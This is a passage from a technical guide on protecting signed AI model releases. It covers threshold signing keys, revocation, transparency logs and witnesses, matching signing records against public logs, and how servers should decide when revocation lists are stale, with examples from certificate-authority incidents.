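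Signers can also read the small files. A comparison with the previous release would show any new files and any changes to the configuration, chat template or wrapper code. It would be safer for every signer to check the hashes and read the small files, and to divide up only the slower tests. If a team saved time by giving each signer a different check, only one person would have reviewed each part, even though three had signed.

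A signer also needs to know that the device is signing the manifest they reviewed. A YubiKey has no screen, so a compromised laptop could show one manifest and send another to the key. If the device displayed the model's root hash, the signer could compare it with a value calculated on another computer. The signing program could also sign only model manifests with the expected name and version.

None of these checks would detect an attacker who altered the model during training, before anyone recorded a hash. The producer would have to rely on its own tests to catch that.

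### Replacing shares after a suspected leak

With a threshold signature, the holders can replace their shares without changing the public key. This is called *resharing*. They add a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0, so the shares change but s doesn't. In the earlier example, adding 4x + 3x² gives

g(x) = 7 + 6x + 4x².

The first three shares are now 17, 35 and 61, and 3 × 17 − 3 × 35 + 61 is still 7. Someone who combines the old share 10 with the new shares 35 and 61 gets 30 − 105 + 61 = −14 instead of 7. In practice, each holder contributes part of the random polynomial, so nobody knows all of it.

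The public key can stay only if the thief has fewer than three shares from the same set:

| What happened | Public key | What the producer does |
|---|---|---|
| One or two shares leaked | Stays | Reshares, and every holder deletes the old share and its backups |
| Two old shares leaked, then one new share | Stays | Reshares again, because old and new shares don't combine |
| Three or more shares from one set leaked | Revoked | Creates a new key and re-signs genuine models |
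| The dealer's copy of the whole key leaked | Revoked | As above |
| Holders signed a malicious model by mistake, but no shares leaked | Stays | Withdraws the model by its hash |

The holders must delete their old shares after each resharing. A thief who has two old shares and later finds a third in a forgotten backup can calculate s, which resharing doesn't change. With regular resharing, a thief has to steal three shares between one resharing and the next, provided that the holders delete the old ones. If the producer can't establish how many shares leaked, it should revoke the key.

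With separate signatures, the producer replaces the leaked key on the list with a new one. Verifiers have to receive the new list, which TUF delivers as a new root file. A verifier that misses the update will still count the stolen key, but the thief needs two more keys.

### Where a threshold is worth the trouble

Root keys are the best place for a signing threshold, because whoever controls them can replace all the other keys, and their holders rarely have to sign. Release keys are the next best place. A producer that publishes a model every two months can reasonably ask three people to check and sign each release. If it also builds test versions every night, it could sign those automatically with a separate key that production servers don't accept.

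A threshold makes little sense for TUF's timestamp role. If the producer signs a new timestamp file every hour, three people would have to give more than 26,000 approvals a year. At the failure rate calculated earlier, the group would also miss about ten signings. The holders would soon automate their approvals, and an attacker could then target the automation. A single online key is usually good enough, since an attacker who steals the timestamp key can't use it to forge a model. Under Sigstore's *root signing* instructions, at least three of five holders sign the root, while the snapshot and timestamp roles each use a single online key.

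### Should revoking need fewer approvals?

Revoking a model should arguably require signatures from fewer key holders than releasing one. A false release can put a malicious model on thousands of servers. A false revocation stops a genuine model from loading, which could be very disruptive for a company whose servers fail closed, but the producer can reverse it.

Requiring two of five key holders to approve, instead of three, saves less time than it may seem. Suppose each holder takes 12 hours on average to respond, with the same chance of responding in each hour until they do. On average, the first response arrives after 2.4 hours, the second after 5.4 and the third after 9.4. The lower threshold therefore saves four hours, which matters little if it took weeks to detect the theft.

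The stronger reason is that attackers could obstruct a revocation. Under a three-of-five rule, any three holders can block it by being absent or refusing to sign, and an attacker who has stolen the only copies of three keys can do the same. Under a two-of-five rule, blocking it takes four holders or keys. Letting any one holder revoke a model would be too risky, since an attacker would have a 4.9% chance of gaining the power to shut it down, compared with 0.098% if two signatures were required. Two of five therefore seems a sensible default for withdrawing a model. One holder could still have the power to suspend a model for a day or two while the others investigate.

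Restoring a withdrawn model should need three approvals, because putting a bad model back into use does as much harm as releasing it. But if two holders can sign a new revocation list, they can also sign one with an entry missing. TUF sets a threshold for each role and doesn't distinguish between adding an entry and removing one. The verifier would therefore have to keep every entry it has seen until three holders sign a notice to remove it. A finished FROST signature doesn't show how many holders took part, so a producer using FROST would also need a separate revocation key, with shares that any two holders can combine.

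## Public logs of signing events

A signing threshold makes forgery harder, but a producer may not learn of a successful forgery until someone finds the malicious model. A *transparency log* can shorten that delay. It is a public list of signing events whose operator can't change or remove entries without leaving evidence. If verifiers reject signatures that aren't in the log, a thief has to record every forgery where the producer can see it.

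Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, was a response to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in which attackers issued hundreds of false certificates. Sigstore's log, Rekor, applies the same method to signatures on software and models.

### A tree of four entries

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs until one value, the root hash, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give the exact rules for certificate logs. For four entries they amount to

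a = H(0, entry 1), b = H(0, entry 2), c = H(0, entry 3), d = H(0, entry 4)

g = H(1, a, b), h = H(1, c, d), root = H(1, g, h).

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Real hashes are too long to work with by hand. Suppose instead that the four entries hash to 12, 35, 50 and 71, and that combining x and y gives the remainder when 3x + 5y is divided by 97:

```
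             54              root
           /    \
         17      20          g, h
        /  \    /  \
      12   35  50   71       a, b, c, d
```

The log signs the root hash together with the number of entries. This *signed tree head* commits the log to every entry in the tree. If the log signs two different roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove that it misbehaved.

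An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. For the third entry, the log supplies the hashes 71 and 17. The verifier hashes its own copy of the entry to get 50, combines 50 with 71 to get 20, and combines 17 with 20 to get 54, which matches the signed root. If the entry had been altered so that it hashed to 49, the verifier would get 39 instead of 54.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier tree head. When the tree had three entries, its root was 17 combined with 50, which is 10. The log gives 50, 71 and 17 to someone who saved that root. They can rebuild the old root, 10, from 17 and 50, and the new root, 54, from all three numbers. If the log had changed the second entry so that it hashed to 36, g would be 22 instead of 17, and the rebuilt old root would be 25 instead of 10. It is easy to find other numbers that produce the same roots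 with this toy formula, but hard with SHA-256.

Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A billion is about 2³⁰, so proving that one entry is among a billion takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log of that size needs at most 31 hashes.

### From the producer to Rekor to the verifier

A model signed in keyless mode passes through two logs:

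1. The producer logs in. Sigstore's certificate authority records the new certificate in a certificate log and issues it.
2. The producer's software signs the manifest and submits the signature and certificate to Rekor. The weights stay on the producer's computer.
3. Rekor adds an entry containing the hash of what the producer signed, the signature and the certificate. It returns an inclusion proof.
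4. The software stores the proof in the signature bundle beside the model.
5. The user's copy of the model-signing library checks the proof along with the signature and the signer's identity.

The bundle includes the proof, so the user can check it offline or after downloading the model from a mirror. The library's documentation describes logging only for keyless signing, so a thief who signs with a stolen bare key or company certificate leaves no entry in the public log.

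### Rekor's second version

Sigstore released a redesigned Rekor in October 2025. The first version looks up entries in a live database, while the new version publishes the log as static files called tiles, which are cheaper to store and copy. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, signers may wait a few seconds for a reply because the log adds entries in batches.

The original Rekor timestamps signatures itself, so an attacker who controls it can backdate them. With Rekor v2, the signer gets a timestamp from a separate service instead. Sigstore runs the public copies of both Rekor and the timestamping service, so they are less independent than they could be, but a producer can choose another timestamping service.

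Sigstore planned to make Rekor v2 the default but dropped that plan in 2026. It wrote in its post on Rekor's evolution that v1 will remain the default on the public service for the foreseeable future. Switching to v2 would break some existing programs, and the move to post-quantum signatures will break them again. By waiting, Sigstore may spare users one of these disruptions. Producers can already opt in to v2.

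NVIDIA wanted to watch the public log Rekor for signatures on a software project called AICR that none of the project's releases had produced. Rekor v1 offers no search by the identity in a keyless certificate, so NVIDIA had to read every entry from every signer. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that this scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so a full day of scanning would have covered about 29 minutes of new entries. Reading v2's tiles is about 100 times faster, which is enough to keep up.

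This leaves a gap, because AICR's verification program accepts entries from either version. Someone who took over AICR's signing identity could record a forgery in v1, where NVIDIA can't keep up. Verifiers could reject v1 entries made after the switch, but AICR's signing software can fall back to v1 if its stored settings are out of date. NVIDIA could also watch Sigstore's certificate log, which has to list every certificate whichever version of Rekor the signer uses.

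### Who is watching

A log doesn't stop a thief from signing. It records a forgery the same way it records a genuine release, so the forgery also has a valid inclusion proof. Sigstore makes signers responsible for looking for certificates they didn't request, and warns that misbehaviour by its own services might also go undetected if no third party monitors the logs.

There seem to be no published figures for how many Sigstore signers monitor the log, or how quickly they notice misuse. The available tools suggest that monitoring lagged well behind signing. *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, a funding proposal to OpenSSF, said that Sigstore was "being widely adopted without a fully fleshed out log monitoring system". Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the resulting work on rekor-monitor, a program that alerts signers when their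 identity appears in the log. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it, but in December 2025 a website where signers could subscribe to alerts was still only planned.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 website certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. The certificates appeared in public logs, but nobody reported them until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. By then Fina had revoked nine of them, but one of the other three had been usable for over three months.

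Cloudflare operates certificate logs and offers a monitoring service, so it was unusually well placed to notice the unauthorized certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) attributes its failure to do so to three problems. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Poor filtering left more alerts than staff could review, and because of this noise the company hadn't turned alerts on for all its own domains. Staff also mishandled two private reports before a message to a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. Microsoft blocked the certificates about ten and a half hours later.

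Cloudflare monitors more than 650,000 customer domains, and its customers had the same trouble with noise. One customer grew tired of alerts about routine renewals and turned them off everywhere. Monitoring should be much easier for a model producer. If it releases a model every two months, it should see about six log entries a year under its release identity, few enough for someone to check each one.

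Signers who don't want to run a monitor can use someone else's, but then they have to trust that it will alert them when it should. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes an extension that lets subscribers check that the notifications they receive are correct. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based systems, points out that certificate monitors can't guarantee that they have fetched every certificate, so they may miss a false one in the log. OpenSSF offers a searchable copy of Rekor for researchers, but tells producers to monitor the log itself.

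### Witnesses against split views

An attacker who controlled both a producer's login and the log could hide a forgery with a split view, showing users a tree that contains the forgery and showing the producer's monitor a tree that doesn't. Both trees would have valid signatures and proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't solve this problem, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

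A *witness* is an independent service that stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the log presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is correct. If a witness has signed the four-entry tree with root 54 and the log then presents a different four-entry tree, the log can't produce a proof linking the two, so the witness doesn't sign. Witnesses don't check whether the entries themselves are genuine, so the producer still has to look for forgeries.

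transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* recommends that users require signatures from a set number of witnesses. The number matters more than one might expect. Suppose a verifier requires m signatures from n witnesses. Honest witnesses will sign only one of two conflicting trees, but the log can show one tree to half of them and the other tree to the rest. Dishonest witnesses will sign both. The attacker then needs

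2m − n

dishonest witnesses to get both trees accepted. With 15 witnesses:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

A bare majority is therefore a weak rule, because the log needs only one accomplice. Requiring 10 or 12 signatures seems a better compromise.

The witnesses also have to be independent. The ArmoredWitness network has placed 15 small devices with custodians around the world, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network. The devices' firmware is open and the team logs every update, which makes a malicious update easier to detect. Still, transparency.dev wants more organisations to run witnesses. In 2026, it listed TrustFabric's own production witness as still in preparation.

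Sigstore added support for witnesses to Rekor v2 in November 2025. Witnesses' signatures protect a user only if the user's software requires enough of them, and software can enforce such a rule incorrectly. OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (2026) describes a bug in the sigstore-go library that let an attacker with one compromised log bypass a similar rule, which required entries in several logs.

### The producer's own records

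A public log entry shows that someone signed a file under the producer's identity. To decide whether the signature was legitimate, the producer needs its own record of the files it intended to sign.

If a hardware module or signing service holds the key, it should record every request, including those it refuses. Each record should include the time, the key, the hash to be signed, the person or automated job that made the request, the people who approved it, and the training run or build that produced the files. The model-signing library can supply part of this by sending a trace of each signing operation to a company's monitoring system. The library has no information about who approved the release, so the release system has to add that.

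Cloudflare's method for reducing unnecessary certificate alerts shows how to match such records with a public log. Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the alerting system couldn't identify which certificates Cloudflare had ordered itself. It already calculated a fingerprint for each certificate, but the ordering system couldn't calculate the same value until it received the finished certificate, and an alert might have gone out by then. Cloudflare now records a hash of the public key before it orders a certificate. When a certificate appears in a log, the alerting system calculates the same hash from the entry and sends an alert if it finds no matching order.

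The public key works for Cloudflare because it makes a new key for every certificate. It would be the wrong choice for a producer with a long-lived key, since a thief's signatures would match too. The producer should use the hash of the signed statement, which it can calculate before signing. The full procedure could be:

1. When the approvers accept a release, the release system records the statement's hash, the model's version, the build and the approvers' names. The signing service can read this record but not edit it.
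2. The signing service records each request and numbers the records in order, so that a missing number reveals a deletion.
3. Every hour, a separate program collects the service's new records and all new public entries under any of the producer's identities.
4. The program matches every signature to an approved release by its hash.
5. If a signature has no match, the program alerts the security team, which treats it as an incident until someone can explain it.

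The pattern of missing records helps the team work out what happened:

| Approved release | Signing service's record | Public entry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A normal release |
| Yes | No | No | The signing job failed or hasn't run |
| Yes | Yes | No | The upload to the log failed |
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone misused the signing service |
| No | Yes | No | Someone misused the service and kept the signature out of the log |
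| No | No | Yes | Someone signed elsewhere with a stolen login or key |

The producer can also log its bare-key signatures and tell verifiers to reject any without an inclusion proof, which would catch offline forgeries made with a stolen bare key. AICR already logs signatures made with keys in a cloud key service, but the model-signing library's documentation doesn't describe a way to do this for bare keys.

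The records also need protection from the people and programs they describe. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) describes a company system in which the service that keeps the log also generates all the short-lived signing keys. This makes it hard to sign without leaving a record, but someone who broke into the service could sign files and tamper with the log. A company can also run its own copy of Rekor, which the model-signing library supports. In Red Hat's example, a monitor checks the log's consistency every minute. That monitor should run on a separate system with different administrators.

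### Logging revocations

A log can also hold revocation notices. If verifiers accept only notices that are in a witnessed log, a producer can't show one customer a list that includes a stolen key and another a list that doesn't. The producer can also spot false notices that others issue in its name. IETF's *RFC 9943* describes a general service that registers signed statements about software and returns receipts. The service doesn't depend on what the statements contain, so it could carry revocation notices.

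An inclusion proof shows that a revocation notice exists, but a verifier usually needs proof that none exists for the model it is about to load. If the revocation list is short, the verifier can download all of it and check that the list's hash is in the log. A large hub might need a *verifiable map*, a Merkle tree with a fixed place for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 hashes. The verifier looks up the place for its model's hash, and the server proves that the place is empty or contains a revocation.

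Such a proof has 256 hashes, or about 8 KB. But nearly all the places are empty, and the verifier can calculate the hashes of empty branches itself, so with a million revocations the server would typically have to send only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A design from Google also records each change to the map, and every root hash the map has had, in an ordinary log, so anyone can replay the changes and check that the map is correct.

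A mirror can still serve an old copy of the map, with a proof valid for that copy that a model hasn't been revoked. The verifier therefore needs to check that the tree head has a recent date, just as it does with TUF's timestamp file.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a public, append-only log of software to control which servers may receive its customers' data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the service, which runs AI models too large for a phone or laptop. When a server starts, its hardware produces a signed statement of the software the server is running. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running "publicly listed software".

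Customers' devices check that a server's software is in the public log before sending the server any data. If an attacker, or Apple itself, installed unlisted software on a server, the devices would refuse to use that server, even if nobody was monitoring the log. Anyone who wanted to run malicious software would therefore have to log it first.

Software listed in the log can still be malicious. According to the text reprinted by ComputerBase, Apple publishes each software image for outside inspection within 90 days of adding it to the log, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner. Devices could therefore trust a malicious image for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. But Apple couldn't later substitute a clean image, because the replacement's hash wouldn't match the log entry.

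### Secrets in a public log

Model producers have more reason than most software companies to keep signing events private. A Rekor entry reveals nothing about the weights, but its certificate includes the signer's identity, which may be an employee's email address or the path of an automated job. If the job's repository were named after an unannounced model, the path would reveal that name, and a burst of entries could suggest that a release was near. If the model later leaked, anyone with the original signed files could use the entry to confirm that they were genuine and see when the producer signed them.

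Attackers have already used certificate logs to find new websites to target, according to *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*. In *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to log certificates for website names that their owners want to keep private. Sigsum, a signature log, stores as little information about each signature as possible, which hides names and email addresses but not the fact that someone signed something.

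A producer can limit what competitors learn from the public log by signing test versions under a separate identity in a private log, and configuring production servers to reject that identity. It can then sign the final model under its public identity on release day, when competitors would learn little from the log that they wouldn't learn from the announcement. Staff need to know about this arrangement in advance, because the model-signing library uses the public log by default, and a single test run with that setting would create a permanent entry.

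A producer that keeps its tests out of the public log still has to monitor the log, in case a thief uses the release login there.

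## What to do when freshness cannot be confirmed

A company's server restarts and begins to load a signed model. The signature is valid and every hash matches the manifest, but the server's newest revocation list expired two hours ago and the server can't download a new one. The producer's website may be down, or an attacker may be blocking a new list that revokes the key that signed this model. The server must decide whether to load the model without knowing which is true.

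### Four results and three decisions

A verifier that can only report "pass" or "fail" can't describe this situation. It needs four results:

| Result | Signature and hashes | Revocation state |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and fresh | Correct | An unexpired list doesn't revoke the model |
| Revoked | Correct | A validly signed list revokes the model's key, identity or hash |
| Invalid | Wrong | Makes no difference |
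| Unknown | Correct | No known revocation, but the newest list has expired |

An expired revocation list can still show that a model is revoked, because a stolen key doesn't become safe again as the list gets older, but it can't show whether other models have been revoked since. If a list has a bad signature, the verifier should ignore it and rely on the last correctly signed one, without counting the bad signature as evidence against the model.

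The right response also depends on what the server is about to do:

| | Admit a new model | Load after a restart | Keep a model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and fresh | Admit | Load | Keep |
| Revoked | Refuse | Load an older approved model | Switch to an older approved model |
| Invalid | Refuse | Fetch a clean copy | Find out whether the running copy came from the altered files |
| Unknown | Refuse for now | Load, for a limited time | Keep, for a longer limited time |

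A company can usually wait a day for a new model, since the old one still works. New models are also where a stolen key is most dangerous, because the thief needs someone to accept a file they have never accepted. A model that is reloading after a restart has already passed a fresh check, so the remaining risk is that the producer has revoked it since. Stopping a running model risks shutting down one that has not been revoked, and it cuts off the people using it.

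### A decision procedure

This pseudocode puts the two tables together:

```
grace = { ADMIT: 0 h, RELOAD: 16 h, KEEP: 44 h }

check(model):
    if the signature or any file hash is wrong:   return INVALID
    try to download the newest revocation list
    if its signature is valid and its version > stored.version:
        stored = new list
    if stored revokes the model's key, identity or hash:

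        return REVOKED
    if now < stored.expiry:                       return FRESH
    return UNKNOWN

decide(model, action):
    result = check(model)
    if result is FRESH:                           return PROCEED
    if result is UNKNOWN
       and now < stored.expiry + grace[action]:
        alert the operators
        return PROCEED
    if result is not INVALID and an unexpired override
       names this model's hash, this action and this result:
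        log the override
        return PROCEED
    if action is ADMIT:                           return REFUSE
    for old in last_known_good, newest first:
        if check(old) is FRESH:                   return SWITCH TO old
    return STOP
```

The producer raises the version number every time it signs a list, even if nothing has changed. The verifier stores a higher-numbered list even if it has expired, because it may contain new revocations.

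The grace period runs from the list's expiry, not from the first failed download. Otherwise, a server that restarted every ten hours would get a new 16-hour allowance each time and never use it up. The grace period also adds to the time an attacker can gain by freezing the list. If each list lasts a day and a server checks hourly, a revoked model could keep running for up to 24 + 44 + 1 = 69 hours after the producer publishes the revocation.

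An override lets a person accept the risk of using a model that the program would refuse. It should cover one model for a short time, such as 24 hours. It also names the check result it applies to, so an override for an "unknown" model stops working if a new revocation list arrives and the result changes to "revoked". One on-call engineer could approve an override for an unknown model, but using a revoked model should require approval from two people, at least one of whom has contacted the producer. There is no override for an invalid model, since the company can download a clean copy.

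An attacker who can block the revocation list can also phone the engineer to persuade them to use the override, claiming to work for the producer and saying the outage is harmless. Staff should call back on a number they already had. The override log should be on a separate system so that someone who breaks into the model server can't delete entries. Even a badly used override does less damage than turning off signature checking, which Docker had to suggest to users when its old certificates expired.

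### When the last good model has the same signer

The last-known-good model is the natural fallback, but the same key may have signed it. If the producer revokes a bare key whose signatures have no trusted timestamps, the loop at the end of the procedure has no model to switch to.

The company can prepare for this by keeping its own signed record of each model it accepts, with the root hash and the date. Suppose it accepted Model A in January and the producer later announces that a thief copied the key on 1 March. The record shows that the company had Model A before the theft, so two people can safely approve that hash until the producer re-signs it. The record doesn't help if the producer can't say when the theft happened. A company that can't tolerate an outage should keep a fallback model signed with a different key, perhaps a smaller one from another producer.

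Falling back to an older model also helps little when the result is "unknown". The older model's status depends on the same expired revocation list, so it fails the same check. Switching makes sense only if the company has a particular reason to suspect the newer model.

Older models can have problems that the newer release fixed, such as a faulty chat template. If a company's procedure accepts old models without a fresh check, an attacker who knows about the fault might block the revocation list to make the company switch back to the older model.

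### The cost of refusing and the cost of being wrong

A company can choose between refusing and proceeding by comparing the expected costs. Let C be the cost of refusing a good model, H the harm from using a revoked one, and P the probability that the model is revoked, given that the list is stale. Proceeding costs P × H on average. The company should refuse when that exceeds C, or

P > C / H.

(Strictly, refusing costs C only if the model is good, but P is so small that this makes no practical difference.)

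If refusing costs $20,000 in lost business and a malicious model would do $50 million of damage, the threshold is 20,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

To find P, let r be the chance that the producer has revoked the model since the last fresh list, b the chance that an attacker then blocks the notice, and o the share of the time that the list is stale for ordinary reasons, such as a broken server. By Bayes' rule,

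P ≈ r·b / (r·b + o).

Suppose r is 1 in 100,000 and b is 50%. If ordinary outages make the list stale 1% of the time, P is 0.000005 / 0.010005, or about 0.0005. That is above the threshold, so the company should refuse. If they make it stale 5% of the time, P is about 0.0001, which is below the threshold, so the company should proceed.

The yearly totals support the same conclusion. Over 1,000 loads, refusing every time the list is stale would prevent an average of $250,000 in damage. If outages make the list stale 1% of the time, unnecessary refusals would cost $200,000. At 5%, they would cost $1 million. The cost equals the damage prevented when the list is stale 1.25% of the time.

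A missing list is therefore weak evidence of an attack if the channel that delivers it fails every week, and stronger evidence if the channel is normally reliable. Improving the channel reduces the number of refusals caused by failing closed and makes each refusal more worthwhile. Two independent channels that are each down 5% of the time are down together only 0.25% of the time. Even if the attacker is half as likely to succeed when they have to block both channels, P rises to about 0.001, and refusing is clearly right.

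The length of an outage also matters, because most ordinary outages end. Suppose ordinary periods of staleness follow an exponential distribution with an average of 12 hours, while an attacker keeps blocking for as long as necessary. After t hours, the chance of an ordinary explanation has fallen from o to o·e^(−t/12), so P rises. If o is 5%, P passes 0.0004 after about 16.6 hours, so the procedure uses a 16-hour grace period.

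The same method gives different grace periods for the other decisions. The costs of refusal here are only illustrations:

| Decision | Cost of refusing | Threshold | Grace period with 1% outages | Grace period with 5% outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a new model | $500 | 0.00001 | None | None |
| Load after a restart | $20,000 | 0.0004 | None | 16 hours |
| Keep a model running | $200,000 | 0.004 | 25 hours | 44 hours |

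*Vulnerability Windows and Exposure Costs*, an October 2026 CircleID post by Verisign's chief technology officer, Burt Kaliski, introduces a framework for measuring how long stale revocation information leaves an organisation exposed and what that exposure costs. Its example is signed email, but both quantities also matter for signed model files.

The least certain input is r, because nobody has published how often producers revoke signed models. If it were one in a million, the company should proceed even with 1% outages. H is also uncertain, because publishers often revoke things that aren't dangerous. If only one revocation in ten concerned a malicious model, the average harm would fall to $5 million and the threshold would rise to 0.004. The company should then load the model in both of the original cases. The calculation seems more useful for finding which assumption determines the decision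 than for giving an answer precise to the hour.

### Blocking one server can stop a service

The most practical objection to failing closed is that it gives attackers an easy way to cause an outage. If they can keep the revocation list from reaching a company for long enough, the company's own verifiers will shut its models down, without the attackers having to steal a key or alter a model.

Browser makers faced this choice with live revocation checks. Mozilla's *Revoking Intermediate Certificates*, which introduced OneCRL, explained that these checks either failed open or slowed connections down. Firefox required a positive answer only for extended validation certificates, which authorities issue after more thorough identity checks. OCSP stapling could have removed the need for a live query, but only about 9% of encrypted connections used it.

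On 12 November 2020, the Apple server that Macs contacted to check developers' certificates became very slow, and many people's apps took minutes to open or didn't open at all. Macs with no internet connection worked normally because the system skipped the check when it couldn't reach the server. The check was meant to fail open, but it had no time limit, so when the server was reachable but slow, the system kept waiting and behaved as if the check failed closed.

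A model verifier can download revocation lists in the background, so that loading never waits for a network reply. It can try several routes, and the grace period covers short failures. These measures don't stop an attacker who can block every route for longer than the grace period. A longer grace period would make that attack harder, but it would give the same extra time to someone hiding a real revocation.

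If a thousand servers hold the same revocation list, all their models stop at once when the grace period ends. The company should get an alert when the list expires, so that staff have the whole grace period to find another way to get a current list or approve an override.

### Publishers make mistakes

A strict verifier also enforces a publisher's errors. On 4 May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used in signing Firefox add-ons expired, and Firefox disabled almost all its users' add-ons, including ad blockers and password managers. Tor Browser, a Firefox-based browser that people use to hide their identity online, lost its script blocker. There was no attack, yet some users ended up less safe than if the browser had ignored the expiry. Mozilla began releasing a fix within hours, so a one-day grace period would have spared most users.

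eMudhra revoked good certificates by accident in January 2025, well before anyone discovered the weak keys that later ruined it. The company's report, filed by naveen.ml (2025), in *eMudhra emSign PKI Services : Issue with revocation as part of automated reissuance*, blames a routine software update on 29 December. On the evening of 7 January, the updated program revoked 854 certificates for 311 domain names while it was processing replacements. eMudhra published the revocations 46 minutes later and noticed the mistake about two and a half hours after that. Most customers had already installed their replacements, so few websites were affected.

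The program also recorded the wrong reason, "Key Compromise" instead of "Superseded". eMudhra never corrected it, arguing that changing the published lists could create new risks and that the replacement certificates used new keys. That was reasonable for websites, but with signed models a single wrong reason code could take a producer's whole catalogue out of use.

GoDaddy's mass revocation in October 2026 involved no stolen keys either. A third party noticed that some policy information in the company's certificates didn't match its published documents, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* (2026). GoDaddy corrected the documents, but industry rules still required it to revoke the 404,607 certificates it counted as affected within five days.

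GoDaddy missed the 18 October deadline. A second report on Mozilla Bugzilla gives the count at that point as 170,566, or 42%. GoDaddy was still contacting customers, including governments, banks and health services, by email, text message and phone. Baran (2026), in *GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures*, reports that the company finished on 21 October and relays its warning that a new certificate could be in a customer's account while the website still used the old one. Ahmed (2026), in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*, lists some of Gibraltar's government websites among those affected.

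The industry's rule-making body, the CA/B Forum, had anticipated this kind of problem. Its *Final Minutes for the CAB Forum plenary Meeting March 26, 2026* (2026) record a discussion of how more explicit policy documents give certificate authorities more chances to break their own rules and have to revoke certificates. An authority that documents its practices carefully may therefore revoke more harmless certificates than one that is vague.

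Model producers can reduce the damage from such mistakes by giving each revocation a reason that verifiers act on. A verifier could stop a model at once if its signing key was stolen, but allow two weeks to replace a signature that the producer had revoked over a paperwork problem. This would have helped GoDaddy's customers, but not those affected by eMudhra's error, where the reason was wrong.

The second safeguard is to test each revocation list before publishing it. The producer can run a verifier with the new list against all its current models and hold the list back if more of them fail than expected. That test would probably have caught eMudhra's 854 entries. The test would also slow down a genuine mass revocation, so someone must be able to release the list by hand, and that person can make mistakes too.

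### Whoever can revoke can switch systems off

The third objection is that if a company's servers act on a producer's revocations, the producer, or a government with authority over the producer, can turn off the company's models.

This happened to websites in 2026. Коммерсантъ's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026) reports that GlobalSign and other foreign certificate authorities have revoked 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organisations since June. In early November, GlobalSign told a Russian domain registrar that it planned another round of revocations, which could affect dozens of organisations. Cimpanu's *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia* (2026) reports that every major certificate provider refused to serve Iran's state-run Fars news agency in July, and that Iranian banks moved to Chinese providers in September.

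Cimpanu traces the revocations to new US Treasury sanctions in May, while TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* points to industry rules, in force from 4 May, that effectively required certificate authorities to screen customers against sanctions lists. Both could be true, since the rules would make existing sanctions harder to overlook. Let's Encrypt can still issue certificates to non-governmental people and organisations in several sanctioned countries, according to its *Updating the Let’s Encrypt Subscriber Agreement to v1.8*.

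In Cimpanu's view, the organisations coped fairly well and most of the trouble fell on their customers. TechRadar reports that seven major Russian banks now use certificates from a state authority that no mainstream browser trusts. Customers have to install the state's root certificate by hand or use a Russian browser. Security researchers have warned that whoever controls that root could use it to intercept traffic. (Some of TechRadar's other claims, such as the ease of attacking Russian systems, come from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which is not neutral.) Revoking certificates to enforce a policy may therefore have made ordinary users less secure.

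A model producer could be ordered to do something similar, and could do so without revoking anything. If it stopped sending new revocation lists to customers in one country, their lists would expire and any verifier that failed closed would stop their models.

Companies can protect themselves by limiting what their verifiers enforce automatically. A verifier could enforce revocations for stolen keys and malicious files, and pass those for licences, sanctions or unpaid bills to a person. The company may still have a legal duty to comply, but its lawyers would make that decision instead of the verifier. A public log of revocations would let outsiders see whether a producer was treating some customers differently. Requiring several key holders to approve each revocation would make it harder for an official to force one through by pressuring a single employee.

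These measures depend on the producer giving the true reason. If it falsely reports that someone has stolen a key, customers cannot check, because a secret theft and an invented one look the same from outside. The last defence is the local override, but a company that used it would be risking its security on its own judgement of the producer's motives.

### Enforcing the decision in Kubernetes

A procedure only works if the server can't skip it when loading a model. Sigstore's model validation operator tries to ensure this on Kubernetes, which runs containers in groups called pods. When someone creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds a container that runs the model-signing tool and must finish before the others start. If verification fails, the other containers don't start.

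Sigstore introduced the operator at version 1.0.1, describing it as an early proof of concept that was still alpha software. The operator acts on the signing tool's two possible results, pass and fail, and has no revocation step. To use the full procedure, a company would have to put its own program in that container.

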